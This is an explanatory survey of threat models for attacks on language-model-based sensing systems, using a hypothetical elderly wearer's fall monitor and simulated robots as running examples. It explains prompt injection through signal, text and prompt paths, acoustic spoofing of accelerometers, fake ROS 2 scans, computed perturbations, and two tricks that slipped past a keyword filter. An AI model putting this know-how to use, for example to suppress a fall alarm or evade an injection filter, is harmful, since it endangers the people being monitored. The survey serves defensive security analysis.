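# Threat models for attacks on sensing systems driven by language models

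## How a language model reads sensors, and what a threat model states

An LLM-based sensing system uses a large language model (LLM) to interpret sensor readings. Other software usually first converts the readings into text or into tokens, the small units the model takes as input. The readings may come from a watch, a phone or a factory pump, and the model may output a label ("walking"), advice ("replace the bearing") or an explanation. Much of the research concerns human activity recognition (HAR), which means using sensor data to infer what a person is doing. The usual sensor is an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which records acceleration and rotation.

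Conventional activity classifiers need many labelled recordings, and they often do badly on people who do not appear in those recordings. A language model has general knowledge about walking, stairs and bathrooms, and it can give reasons for its answer. But text in its input can change what it does, a weakness the older classifiers did not have. Security researchers describe such dangers with a threat model, which states what an attacker wants, can reach and knows, and what counts as success. This work has barely begun for sensing systems. *AegisAgent* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes itself as the first systematic study of injection attacks on LLM-based activity recognition.

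### One reading, from the wrist to the alarm

Suppose an elderly man wears a wrist monitor. Its IMU takes 50 measurements a second, and every four seconds the system has to choose one of five activities: walk, run, sit, stand or fall. If it chooses "fall", the software alerts a carer. This hypothetical monitor is an ordinary one, and the notation of Wang and colleagues applies to it directly.

The signal *x* is the four-second block of measurements. A translator *g* turns the signal into a description, *d* = *g*(*x*). The software then joins the description to a task instruction *s* and, optionally, some context *c*. The result is the prompt, which is everything the model receives at once:

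*p* = *s* ⊕ *d* ⊕ *c*

The sign ⊕ only means that one piece of text follows another. The language model *f* returns the answer, *y* = *f*(*p*). For one bad moment in the bathroom, the benign prompt might read:

> You monitor an elderly person through a wrist sensor. Choose the one activity that best fits the readings: walk, run, sit, stand or fall. Answer with that word only.
>
> Readings from the last 4 seconds: acceleration stays near 1 g for 2 seconds, dips to 0.3 g, peaks at 3.4 g and returns to 1 g. After the peak the wrist hardly moves.
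>
> The wearer is 81 years old and lives alone. He is in the bathroom. The time is 07:10.

This prompt contains an instruction, a description and context, in that order. A sensor on a wrist at rest reads 1 g, the pull of gravity, so the dip suggests a body dropping and the peak suggests an impact. The model should answer "fall", and the context makes that answer more plausible. These lines are the model's only information about the man, so if they are wrong, it has no other measurement of his wrist to correct them with.

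### What different systems put in place of the description

Published systems differ most in the translator *g*. In *HARGPT*, Ji, Zheng and Wu (2024) use almost no translation. They thinned the recordings to ten readings a second and printed the numbers in the prompt, axis by axis. The prompt also tells the model to act as an expert, names the device and its place on the body, lists the candidate activities and asks for a step-by-step analysis. They tested GPT-4 on wrist-worn recordings of four easily distinguished activities. On people absent from the training data, it reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.795, while the best conventional classifier reached 0.588. When they replaced the closing request for analysis with a request for a direct answer, GPT-4's score dropped to 0.465. Changing one sentence of the prompt therefore affected the score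 more than the choice between GPT-4 and the best conventional classifier. The change was not an attack, but it gives some idea of how much a sentence written by an attacker might affect the output.

Raw sensor readings alone are not always enough. *Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for IMU-based Fine-grained Human Activity Understanding* (2025) describes a harder test, in which three models had to recognise the 26 letters of the alphabet from IMU data. Without examples, all three scored about the same as guessing (3.85%) or worse. With a few labelled examples in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 rose from roughly 3% to roughly 59%, while LLaMA-3-8B stayed under 1%. The success of *HARGPT* therefore depends on the task and the model, and nearly all of a system's accuracy can come from the examples in its prompt.

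Other systems summarise the sensor data before passing it to the model. The system in *On-device Large Multi-modal Agent for Human Activity Recognition* (2025) cuts nine channels of data into overlapping windows of 200 samples and prompts Llama-3-8B with statistical features instead of the full sequence. The wrist monitor also summarises first, but its translator puts the statistics into words.

LLaSA, a question-answering system for motion data, gives its language model the signal as vectors. Its designers, Imran, Khan and colleagues (2024), explain in *LLaSA* that an encoder compresses the signal into numerical vectors, and a projection layer maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The model receives the projected vectors together with the user's question. The appendix to *AegisAgent*, by Wang and colleagues, instead presents LLaSA as a system that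 writes short descriptions of the motion into a prompt. Such descriptions were part of the training data, for which the designers used GPT-4o-mini to write captions of at most 25 words, along with longer narrations, for 35,960 recordings. At run time the system writes no description of the motion for the model to read, so an attacker has no such text to alter.

ContextGPT has a similar discrepancy. Wang and colleagues show a prompt for it that contains both the wearer's surroundings and a summary of the IMU readings, but in the original design (Arrotta, Bettini and colleagues, 2024) the language model receives only the surroundings. Software converts location data and other sources into facts such as "at the park", "low speed" and "cloudy", and writes them as an English sentence. The model then lists the activities possible in those circumstances. A separate neural classifier uses this list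 and the inertial data to give each activity a probability. In the notation above, the language model receives *s* and *c* but no *d*. A false context could still mislead the language model, though the inertial data would then counteract the error in the classifier.

Arrotta and colleagues also found that small changes in wording affected the model's output. When their software described someone as being "on" a public transport route, the model sometimes took this to mean that the person was on a bus or a train, and it ruled out driving and cycling. The mistake became much rarer when the software described the same facts with the phrase "following/close to" a route.

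*MotionGPT* (2023) is further from a wrist monitor than its place in this literature suggests. Its input is the three-dimensional motion of a body, and it generates and captions movement. An encoder turns a sequence of frames into a shorter sequence of vectors *ẑ*ᵢ, and the system replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a learned codebook:

*z*ᵢ = arg min over *z*ₖ of ‖*ẑ*ᵢ − *z*ₖ‖

The number of the chosen entry serves as a motion token. These tokens share a vocabulary with ordinary text, so one input can contain both an English question and a dance sequence. According to *MotionGPT3* (2025), a later design that gives motion its own weights, the original fails to properly answer questions unrelated to motion. A model this narrow may be hard to divert to an unrelated task, although this is a guess based on the design, not a measured result.

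Wang and colleagues describe the fifth system in their experiments, IMUGPT 2.0, as generating artificial IMU data from text descriptions, unlike the other systems. An ordinary classifier then learns from that data. But their appendix shows IMUGPT 2.0 answering a prompt about a wearer's current activity. It is safest to read their results as applying to the prompts they print, which are not always the prompts of the systems they name.

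### Instruction and data in one channel

A well-designed database receives a query separately from the values to search for, so a customer's surname cannot become part of the query. A language model has no such separation. The sign ⊕ joins instruction, description and context into one sequence, and the model computes its answer from all of it. Designers can add headings, delimiters or separate slots for the operator's text and the user's, but these are also marks in the same sequence. Training can teach a model to treat them as boundaries, though it may still misinterpret them. Even LLaSA, which does not convert its sensor readings into written language, passes them to the model in one sequence with the question.

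In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this confusion inside models by measuring attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token as it produces the next one. With ordinary input, certain components of Llama-3-8B gave a lot of weight to the original instruction just before the answer began. When the data contained a hostile instruction, weight moved towards that instruction. The original instruction received less attention under types of attack that succeeded more often. This is a correlation from text tasks without sensors, but it is what one would expect of a model that has to infer which words are instructions.

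Prompt injection exploits this confusion by placing content in a model's input that serves the attacker's aim instead of the assigned task. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) traces the term to Perez and Ribeiro, who also demonstrated basic attacks. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) gives a stricter definition and presents its framework as the first formal one. As Hung and colleagues restate it, an application has an instruction and data for a target task *t*. The attacker adds a separator and an instruction for another task *j* to the data, and the application carries out *j* instead of *t*.

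Wang and colleagues use "prompt injection" more loosely. Their formal definition also requires an injected task, but their catalogue of attacks includes random noise added to the accelerometer signal. Noise contains no instruction or task, so under the stricter definition adding it is an ordinary attack on a classifier's input, of a kind that predates language models in sensing. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who learns that prompt injection defeated a sensing system still needs to find out what the attacker injected.

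In a direct prompt injection, the attacker gives the hostile text to the model personally, for example by typing it into the wrist monitor's companion app. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in outside material that the system later reads, such as a care record from which the software copies the context. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, draw the line by trust: the system's own instruction is trustworthy, while retrieved documents, web pages and the results of tool calls are not. (They reserve the word "prompt" for the instruction alone, whereas *p* above includes the data.)

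Sensor readings also come from outside, so by this standard they should be trusted no more than a web page, but they leave little room for an instruction. If *g* fills in a fixed form with numbers, someone who shakes the wrist monitor can choose only among the descriptions *g* can write, none of which is an instruction. To inject one, an attacker needs somewhere to enter free text.

### The four parts of a threat model

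A usable threat model states the attacker's goal, access and knowledge, and a condition for success. The DataFilter paper, by Wang and colleagues, states all four in one paragraph. The attacker wants the model to follow an injected instruction. He can add text to the data but cannot change the system's instruction or the template around it, though he knows both in full. He succeeds if the model treats his text as an instruction rather than as data.

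In *AegisAgent*, by contrast, the attacker can modify the prompt itself and knows the model's architecture and weights. The filter that Wang and colleagues built cleans the data on the assumption that the instruction is intact, so it offers no assurance against this attacker. Both papers concern "prompt injection", but a success rate from one has little bearing on the other. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) classifies indirect injections along nine dimensions, considering the hostile instruction together with the user's task and the surrounding system. It recommends that designers of defences name the categories they cover instead of claiming protection against prompt injection as a whole.

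Most of these parts have counterparts in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and access. That access may extend to the raw signal, the description or the assembled prompt. The taxonomy has no heading for the condition for success, so experimenters have to supply their own, and they do not agree on one.

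As for goals, someone attacking the wrist monitor may want any of four things:

- Wrong interpretation: the man falls, and the model reads the signal or its description as "sit".
- Task redirection: the model abandons the choice among five activities and pursues some other task or objective.
- Drifted meaning or contaminated context: the model still tries to do its job, but a shifted sense of "fall" or a false note about the wearer's habits leads it to another label.
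- Injected command: text hidden in the input names an action, such as switching off the alerts, and connected software carries it out.

NIST sorts attacks by the system property they violate. Integrity, in the usual security sense, means that the system's outputs and actions are proper, and availability means that users can use the service when they need it. The index of Vassilev and colleagues lists both prompt injection and indirect prompt injection under each property. NIST has since reported an unspecified error on the page where the index begins, but the classification of indirect injection does not depend on that page, because their chapter on the subject has separate sections for availability and integrity attacks. The chapter also has a section on privacy attacks, which matter for a device that records an old man's mornings but fall outside the four goals above.

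A wrong interpretation violates integrity, and so does a wrong label that results from drifted meaning or a false context. Redirection violates integrity if the model returns the attacker's chosen label regardless of the readings, and availability if it returns irrelevant prose that the alarm software cannot parse, which leaves the carer without a working monitor. An injected command that switches off the alerts violates both, because the system carries out an unauthorized action and the service then stops. Repeated integrity errors can also lead to a loss of availability, since a carer who receives twenty false alarms in a night may well mute the device.

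## What the attacker can reach and know

Between the man's wrist and the model's answer, an attacker can interfere in three places. Wang and colleagues call them the signal path, the text path and the prompt path. In the notation of the wrist monitor, with a prime on each altered item:

- Signal path: the attacker changes the readings, so *d*′ = *g*(*x*′) and *p*′ = *s* ⊕ *d*′ ⊕ *c*.
- Text path: the attacker changes the description, so *p*′ = *s* ⊕ *d*′ ⊕ *c*, although *x* is genuine.
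- Prompt path: the attacker changes the assembled prompt *p*, including the instruction and the context.

The paper applies these boundaries inconsistently. Its signal path also includes text that represents the signal, so an edit to a printed acceleration value could belong to the signal path or the text path. Its formal definitions put mislabelled examples on the text path, but its catalogue of attacks gives them a prompt-path formula. The simplest rule is to classify an attack by the earliest item the attacker changes.

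### Who could have the access

Someone standing near the wearer may be able to reach the signal path. The wearer can reach it just by moving the wrist, and a program can reach it by feeding false readings to the software. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) models threats to a robot that plans with a cloud-hosted language model. It includes a rarer attacker who has sustained physical access and inserts hardware between a sensor and the onboard computer.

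The text path runs through software. Wang and colleagues mention compromised middleware (software that carries data between programs), upstream interfaces and manipulated conversion modules. For the wrist monitor, this would mean taking over the phone app that runs *g*, or altering its output on the way to a server. Nagaraja and colleagues include attackers who alter network traffic but exclude anyone who already has privileged access to the system's computers. This would rule out many text-path attackers, since someone who controls the conversion module has usually broken in already.

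Access to the prompt varies. A user can type into the companion app, and a nurse or an outside company can write text that the software later copies into the context. Whoever controls the component that assembles the prompt can rewrite all of it. *AegisAgent* assumes the attacker has this last kind of access, but most of the attacks need much less. Of the eight in the catalogue's prompt category, seven only add text to the end of the prompt, and the eighth replaces the role that the prompt gives the model. The wrist monitor's prompt ends with the context, so the author of a care note could in principle add text at the end if the software copies the note unfiltered.

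### Sound that registers as movement

The accelerometers in phones and watches are usually MEMS devices (micro-electro-mechanical systems), which have moving parts cut into a chip. Movement displaces a small mass on springs, and the chip turns the displacement into a voltage. Sound also pushes on the mass. At the resonant frequency, typically several thousand hertz, it can push hard enough to produce a reading. In 2017 Trippel, Weisse and colleagues, in *WALNUT*, modelled the measured acceleration *m* as the true acceleration *a* plus a contribution from the sound:

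*m*(*t*) = *a*(*t*) + *A*₁*A*₀ cos(2π*Ft* + *φ*)

*F*, *A*₀ and *φ* are the frequency, amplitude and phase of the sound, and *A*₁, at most 1, measures how strongly the sound acts on the mass.

A well-designed chip filters out such a fast vibration before taking a reading. Trippel and colleagues found two flaws that let the sound through. One is that the filter in some chips is too weak. Suppose the mass in the wrist monitor resonates at 5,000 Hz. The monitor takes 50 readings a second, so a 5,000 Hz tone completes exactly 100 cycles between readings. Every reading falls at the same point in the wave, so the chip reports a constant false acceleration. The attacker can shape this false signal by varying the loudness or phase of the sound.

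In other chips, the vibration overloads the amplifier, which cuts off one side of the wave more than the other. The wave then no longer averages zero, and the filter lets the average through. The attacker can control the readings by changing only the loudness of the sound, without knowing when the chip takes them.

Of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, 15 were vulnerable to attack through the filter and 13 through the amplifier. The researchers made plots of the readings spell "WALNUT". Control through the filter lasted one or two seconds on digital sensors and tens of seconds on analogue sensors with accurate converters. They reported that control through the amplifier could continue indefinitely. The test conditions were favourable, with a speaker 10 cm from the sensor, at about 110 decibels, in an isolation chamber. But the researchers also attacked finished products. They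 used a $5 speaker to add 3,000 steps an hour to a Fitbit, and they steered a toy car controlled by a phone's accelerometer by playing a music file through the phone's own speaker.

Tu, Lin and colleagues objected in *Injected and Delivered* (2018) that the filter attacks used exposed sensors wired to a circuit board, where the attacker could see the readings and how the board sampled them. Inside a finished device, a slight drift in the sampling rate spoils the alignment. If the tone completes *n* cycles between readings, the frequency of the false signal shifts by *n* times the drift. For the 5,000 Hz tone, a drift of 0.01 readings a second turns the constant acceleration into a wave that rises and falls once a second.

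Their own method uses the wave by raising the volume while the false reading points in the direction they want and lowering it otherwise, or by switching between two frequencies to reverse the wave's course. From half a metre away, they made a motionless iPhone 5 register a turn of 1,008 degrees in about 25 seconds. Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices they tested, and they could steer 17 to some useful degree.

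Tu and colleagues had more control through gyroscopes, which measure rotation, than through accelerometers. A small balancing robot and a stabilising handle for people with tremor malfunctioned when attacked through the accelerometer, but did not follow the attacker's direction. Tu and colleagues also needed to watch how a device reacted, for example when a motor sped up, and usually took 10 to 60 seconds to find a workable frequency. A wrist monitor has no motor, so it would not give an attacker that kind of feedback.

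None of these experiments involved a language model. Applied to the wrist monitor, they suggest that a false fall would be easier to produce than a hidden one, because the sound adds to the real movement rather than replacing it. To invent a fall while the man sits still, the attacker must add a dip and a peak within one four-second block, and a second or two of control might be enough. The peak could still be hard to produce, because it is 2.4 g above the resting value. When Trippel and colleagues swept through the frequencies, the six sensors they list for fitness use gave false readings of at most 1.9 g. Tuning the attack can raise that figure. Another sensor reached 1.8 g in the sweep and 5 g in either direction under a tuned attack.

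To hide a real fall, the attacker would have to cancel the dip and the peak as they happened, on whichever axes the man fell. A review, *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019), lists precise control of all three axes at once as an open question. Masking the fall with false vibration looks easier, but the attacker could not then count on the label being "sit". Adding more kinds of sensor does not guarantee protection either. *Light Commands* (2020), a paper on laser attacks against voice assistants, reports that earlier researchers showed sound could also be used against software that combines accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers.

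Wang and colleagues cite earlier sensor attacks as evidence that their signal-path attacks are feasible. These attacks are random noise and an offset that grows steadily along one axis, both defined as formulas applied to the data. Sound most readily produces some kind of false fluctuation. A steady offset requires the finer control that the amplifier flaw gives, so evidence that one attack is feasible is little evidence that the other is.

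### False readings over a robot's network

An attacker can also falsify readings after the sensor has taken them. ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) lets a robot's programs exchange messages on named channels called topics. Without its optional security features, it does not check who sends a message, so any program on the robot or on another machine that can join the messaging network can publish false readings on the topic that carries sensor data.

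In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested this against a simulated robot controlled by a language model. The attack program published fake laser-scanner readings ten times a second. Unaltered software then sorted each scan's 360 distances into eight directions and described in words which were blocked. It placed this description in the system prompt, the part that holds the operator's instructions. The model acted on the false obstacles in every run.

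This is a signal-path attack in *AegisAgent*'s terms, although the attacker never disturbs the sensor. The translator works normally, and the attacker needs no access to the application's code or the prompt template. The false readings also bypassed Dorzhiev's filter for hostile text, because it examined only the user's part of the prompt. Authentication would stop the attack by preventing unauthorised programs from publishing readings. Dorzhiev says deployments usually lack authentication, but gives no count.

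### How much the attacker knows

An attacker may be able to change a great deal while knowing little about the model, or the reverse. Huang, V B and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, sort attackers by knowledge:

- A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's weights and the robot's programming interface.
- A gray-box attacker knows some of it, such as which model does the planning, but not the motor controllers or hardware safety filters.
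- A black-box attacker has no inside knowledge and can only supply inputs, such as typed or spoken commands.

They consider white-box attacks the most powerful but the least practical, because such attacks usually require an insider or a leak. Black-box attacks are the most practical but may take a lot of trial and error.

Wang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker because most of the systems are described in publications and some have open code. But a published design does not reveal the weights of a commercial model, and two of the four models they used to produce activity labels, GPT-4o and Gemini, are closed. Their catalogue of attacks also makes no use of the assumption. An attacker with the weights could calculate which small change would move the answer furthest, but the fifteen listed attacks include typing errors, synonyms, irrelevant requests, a long unrelated story and random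 noise. Someone could write or generate all of these without the weights.

Their results are therefore more relevant to ordinary attackers than the stated threat model suggests, at least where those attackers can place text in the same position. The results are weaker evidence about defence, because fifteen generic edits don't test a system against an attacker who uses the weights to search for a better edit.

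On the signal path, the useful knowledge is mostly about hardware. Trippel and colleagues assume that the attacker can buy and study a device substantially identical to the target. This is reasonable, since both specimens of each sensor model behaved identically in their tests. To choose a label, the attacker would also need to know what *g* outputs for a given signal and how the language model interprets that output. The language model's weights would help with only part of this.

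An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Knowing the defence is separate from knowing the model. None of the fifteen attacks in *AegisAgent* was built to evade its defence. Dorzhiev did consider an attacker who knows the filter's rules. The filter blocked every attack that matched a known pattern. Against 19 disguised instructions, each tried 30 times, it failed in 58 of 570 trials, and all 58 came from two instructions. One used a verb missing from the filter's keyword list, and the other broke up its words with hyphens. An attacker who revised each failed instruction and tried again might do better than this fixed set.

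### Whether so much access makes injection pointless

Someone who can rewrite the whole prompt has simpler options than prompt injection. They could replace the description of the fall with a description of a man sitting, and the model would do its assigned job on false data. Nagaraja and colleagues point out that an attacker on the connection to a cloud-hosted model can change the answer as well as the prompt, so the attacker might not need to change the prompt at all. The objection is therefore a good one when the attacker fully controls the prompt path. It is much weaker when the attacker is the author of a care note, who can add a few sentences but cannot change the readings, the instruction or the answer.

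Dorzhiev concedes the equivalent point about robots. An attacker who can publish false scans on the same unprotected network can also send commands directly to the motors and take control at once. The argument for studying false scans anyway is that they make the controller itself issue the harmful command. A safety monitor that allows any command the model has approved would allow this one, and the logs would show a robot reacting sensibly to an obstacle. The experiment also tests whether the model checks its readings before acting on them, which direct motor commands could not do.

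The argument about logs is persuasive, and it also applies to the wrist monitor. If someone blocked the alarm, the record would show the answer "fall" with no alert after it, whereas if someone falsified the readings, it would show a man sitting down. But the false readings would go undetected only until someone compared the log with another source, such as a camera or a record of which program sent each message. In the robot that Nagaraja and colleagues model, no component keeps logs that would reveal tampering. This makes a false scan hard to trace, but it may also allow an intruder to send direct commands and edit the record afterwards.

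The part about monitors matters most where designers have protected the motor topic but left the sensor topics open, because an attacker can then act only through false readings. Dorzhiev tested neither a monitor of this kind nor an investigator's reading of the logs. The attack ran in simulation with no live scanner publishing at the same time, so genuine and false scans never contradicted each other. The described set-up also gave the model no second sensor to compare with the scan. Dorzhiev calls the perfect success rate expected under these conditions. The result confirms that this controller had no consistency check, but it cannot show whether a model with conflicting evidence would detect the false scans.

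### Whether the attacker has to be nearby

Wang and colleagues write that prompt injection, unlike traditional attacks on motion sensors, "requires no physical contact or specialized hardware". This overstates the difference in the signal path, because acoustic attacks do not require contact either, though the attacker usually has to be close. Among the balancing and stabilising devices that Tu and colleagues could affect, the maximum distance for any observable effect ranged from 0.1 to 7.8 metres, and they estimate that real control works at a half or a third of that distance. The equipment ranged from the $5 speaker used on the Fitbit to Tu and colleagues' own signal generator, 50-watt amplifier and directional horn.

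The attacker doesn't even need to be nearby if the target has a speaker. Trippel and colleagues suggest that an email or a web page could start the sound, and IEEE Spectrum's *Smartphone Accelerometers Can Be Fooled by Sound Waves* reports that they prompted the phone in the toy-car demonstration remotely. To send false scans over a robot's network, the attacker needs only access to that network.

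The claim is correct about contact on the text path but understates the attack's difficulty. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker can start remotely through a natural-language interface. That interface alone does not let the attacker edit the output of *g*, which requires compromising a program or intercepting its traffic.

The claim fits the prompt path best, where a remote user can type an instruction or an outside author can plant one in a record. It fits less well when the system takes in text through a camera, since someone may have to place a sign where the robot will see it. A wearer who wants to deceive the device can already touch it. IEEE Spectrum notes that the researchers logged 2,100 false steps in 40 minutes and earned 21 points on a health-tracking site, but a wearer could try for the same points by shaking their wrist.

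## Making the system misread its sensors

An attacker can make the wrist monitor miss a fall without changing its instructions. The model may answer the right question with one word from the right list of five activities and still be wrong because the description of the readings is false. In the notation above, *s* and *c* are genuine and only *d*′ is false. The attacker adds no command for the model to obey or refuse.

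### Any wrong answer, or a chosen one

When the man falls, an untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs anything except "fall", but a targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs the answer the attacker chose in advance, such as "sit".

An attacker who wants to hide a fall hardly needs to control which wrong label the system gives, because any of the other four labels leaves the carer without an alert. Random disruption may therefore be enough to suppress an alarm. Raising a false alarm requires some steering towards the "fall" label. If the man is sitting and the attack changes "sit" to "stand", it would count as a success in an untargeted study, but no alarm would sound.

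### Noise and drift

Of the fifteen attacks that Wang and colleagues catalogue, two change only the raw signal. Noise injection adds a random error to each measurement:

*x*′[*k*] = *x*[*k*] + *e*[*k*]

Here *k* numbers the samples, and *e* comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance *σ*². The drift attack adds an offset that grows by the same amount at every sample:

*x*′[*k*] = *x*[*k*] + *a*·*k*·*v*

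The number *a* sets how much the sensor drift grows per sample, and *v*, taken here as a unit vector, sets its direction. Sensor drift is unrelated to semantic drift, which is a shift in what words mean. Neither formula includes a target label for the attack, and the catalogue gives no values for *σ*, *a* or *v*.

To see what drift does, take 100 samples, which the wrist monitor collects in two seconds. Number them from 0 to 99 and let *a* be 0.01 m/s² per sample. The last offset is then 0.99 m/s², about a tenth of gravity. The average offset is 0.01 × 49.5, so the mean rises by 0.495 m/s². The variance of the whole numbers from 0 to *n* − 1 is (*n*² − 1)/12, or 833.25 for *n* = 100, which gives the ramp a variance of 0.01² × 833.25 ≈ 0.083. The variance of the altered signal also depends on how the ramp and the real movement vary together:

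Var(*x*′) = Var(*x*) + Var(ramp) + 2 Cov(*x*, ramp)

If the two are uncorrelated, the last term is zero and the variance rises by about 0.083. If the real acceleration were falling during those two seconds, the variance would rise less, or even drop.

The effect on the model depends on what the translator *g* does with these numbers. Wang and colleagues print a sample description that consists of three variances and a step frequency. They give no units, but if the variances are in (m/s²)², the drift along the *y* axis changes the description as follows:

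| | Variance on *x* axis | Variance on *y* axis | Variance on *z* axis | Step frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 2.1 Hz |
| After | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 2.1 Hz |

This assumes that the software still finds the same step frequency, which is likely because a straight ramp has no rhythm. The doubled variance on the *y* axis suggests livelier movement, although the false signal is a slow, steady climb. The description omits the rise in the mean. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.29 m/s² on the same axis would produce almost the same description, so the model could not distinguish the two attacks from each other or from a more active wearer. A system that prints the raw numbers, as *HARGPT* does, would at least show the climb.

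The translator can also remove an attack's effect. If the variances are in units of *g*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, the same ramp adds less than 0.001, and the description does not change at two decimal places. Another sample description gives the reading in words, as "large fluctuations" on one axis. If software chooses such a phrase by a threshold, an attack that does not push the reading across the threshold leaves the text unchanged, while a slightly larger one that does changes the whole phrase.

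The wrist monitor's own description gives levels of acceleration. Over the full block of 200 samples, the drift reaches 1.99 m/s², or about 0.2 g. If the drift is in the direction of gravity, the description may show acceleration returning to 1.2 g after the impact. But the dip to 0.3 g and the peak of 3.4 g shift by at most 0.2 g, so they should still look like a fall. Hiding them would require a much larger drift or a different attack.

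### Perturbations computed against a model

Unlike the noise and drift formulas, an adversarial perturbation is tailored to a particular model. The attacker calculates a small change that will greatly alter that model's output. Much of the available evidence on language models that read numbers comes from forecasting, where the output is a series of future values instead of an activity label.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can query the model but cannot see its weights or training data. The attacker adds a small random change to the input and checks whether the forecast moves closer to a target sequence. The attacker uses the result to estimate a direction for each reading, then shifts each reading in that direction by a small fixed amount, limited to 2% of the dataset's mean. Each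 model received 96 past values and forecast the next 48.

When GPT-4 forecast road traffic in Istanbul, its mean absolute error was 0.779 on clean data. The calculated perturbation raised the error by 56%, to 1.214, while random noise of the same strength raised it by 11%, to 0.864. The comparison with noise separates the effect of the calculation from the effect of merely disturbing the data. The same attack raised the errors of two conventional forecasters by only 2% and 4%. However, they had been trained on the dataset and GPT-4 had not, so the gap may not be due to the language model itself.

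The attack's effect varied across models and datasets. For TimeGPT, a model pretrained on time series, the error on one set of electricity-transformer data rose only from 0.192 to 0.198. On another set, LLaMA 2's error was slightly higher with random noise (0.429) than with the calculated perturbation (0.425). The paper's claim that its attack was significantly more disruptive than noise across all models and datasets is therefore too strong.

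Liu and colleagues call their attack targeted, and mathematically it is, but its purpose is to disrupt forecasts. Its target is white noise, a sequence in which each value is independent of the last. An attacker who wanted a forecast of light traffic on a busy road would need a different target.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, did use such targets. They attacked six forecasting models pretrained on large collections of data from many fields. One formula covers both kinds of attack:

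*δ*\* = arg max over *δ* of *q*·*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*)

The perturbation is *δ*, and *L* measures the distance between the altered forecast and a reference *y*. When *q* = +1, *y* is the model's original forecast and the attack pushes the output away from it. When *q* = −1, *y* is the forecast the attacker wants and the attack pulls the output towards it. These target forecasts scale the original, flip it, add a steady drift or shift selected points. The attacker may change only a limited share of the readings, each by a limited amount. By default, the attack alters the most recent readings, which proved the most vulnerable.

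They report that small perturbations could reverse a trend, add a drift or change the amplitude of a forecast. This is better evidence of steering than the white-noise attack, but these forecasting models take the series directly, without a translator that turns it into a description. A 2% change to a wrist reading of 1 g gives 0.98 or 1.02 g, and the wrist monitor would describe either as "near 1 g". An attacker would have to include the translator in the calculation and find a change that still alters the description.

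Such an attack is even harder to carry out on a live sensor. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that existing forecasting attacks calculate a separate perturbation for each input. Many systems, including the on-device activity recogniser described earlier, cut their data into overlapping windows, so one reading belongs to several inputs. The separate perturbations may then require different values for that reading, but a false signal at the sensor can give it only one.

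A calculated perturbation may also leave traces. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), a study of energy forecasting with time-series language models, the attack changed only 40% of the time steps and did almost as much damage as one that changed them all. The detector took subsamples of the sequence, each containing every fourth reading, and flagged inputs whose subsamples had low similarity to one another. It missed 1.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5.8% of clean inputs, although the threshold had been chosen for a false-alarm rate of 1%. Plain sensor drift might be harder for this detector to catch, because subsamples of a steady ramp would still resemble one another.

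### The right answer to a false scene

The attacks described so far try to make a model draw the wrong conclusion from nearly correct data. Dorzhiev instead gave the simulated robot's model entirely false laser scans, from which it mostly drew sensible conclusions. He ran a baseline and three attacks, 30 times each, using only DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| False scan | Description given to the model | Action |
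|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m in every direction (baseline) | All eight directions clear | Move forward |
| 0.3 m ahead, 3.5 m elsewhere | Front close, the rest clear | Turn left, 30 of 30 |
| 0.3 m in every direction | All eight directions close | Stop, 30 of 30 |
| 3.5 m ahead, 0.3 m elsewhere | Front clear, the rest close | Stop, 30 of 30 |

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the study counts as successful, was 100% for each attack. A robot should turn when something blocks its way and stop when obstacles surround it, so in at least the first two attacks the operator would have wanted the same actions if the scans had been genuine. A controller that ignored its scanner would have scored 0% but driven into real walls. The 100% rate therefore shows that the controller lacked a consistency check, not that it disobeyed, and is not comparable with success rates for attacks in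 which a malicious sentence overrides an order.

The last attack is less clear-cut because the robot stopped even though the way ahead was open. Dorzhiev's explanation is that once enough directions are blocked, a "boxed-in" rule outweighs the clear path. But he tested only one, seven and eight blocked directions, and the single blocked direction was the front. The experiment therefore cannot locate a threshold or separate the effect of the number of obstacles from that of their position. The 90 successes also came from repeating three scenes, with the model set to vary its answers as little as possible, so they are not 90 different tests.

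The robot's model had no second source to contradict the scan, but the language model in *DURA-CPS* (2025), which controlled a simulated autonomous vehicle, also had visual input. When the experimenters inserted a ghost obstacle into the sensor data, the visual input contradicted it, but the model consistently reacted as if the obstacle were real, often proposing immediate braking or sharp deceleration. A separate safety monitor often flagged braking that was too abrupt, but this did not check whether the obstacle was real. When the experimenters faked aggressive movements by other vehicles, the model usually waited much longer than necessary. In three runs, 20% of the total, the vehicle remained stuck until the simulation timed out.

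These results suggest that adding a sensor gives little protection unless some part of the system compares its readings with those of the other sensors and acts on any disagreement. They are weaker evidence that the model overlooked the conflict. A needless stop is usually less harmful than a collision, so braking for an obstacle that only one source reports can be reasonable.

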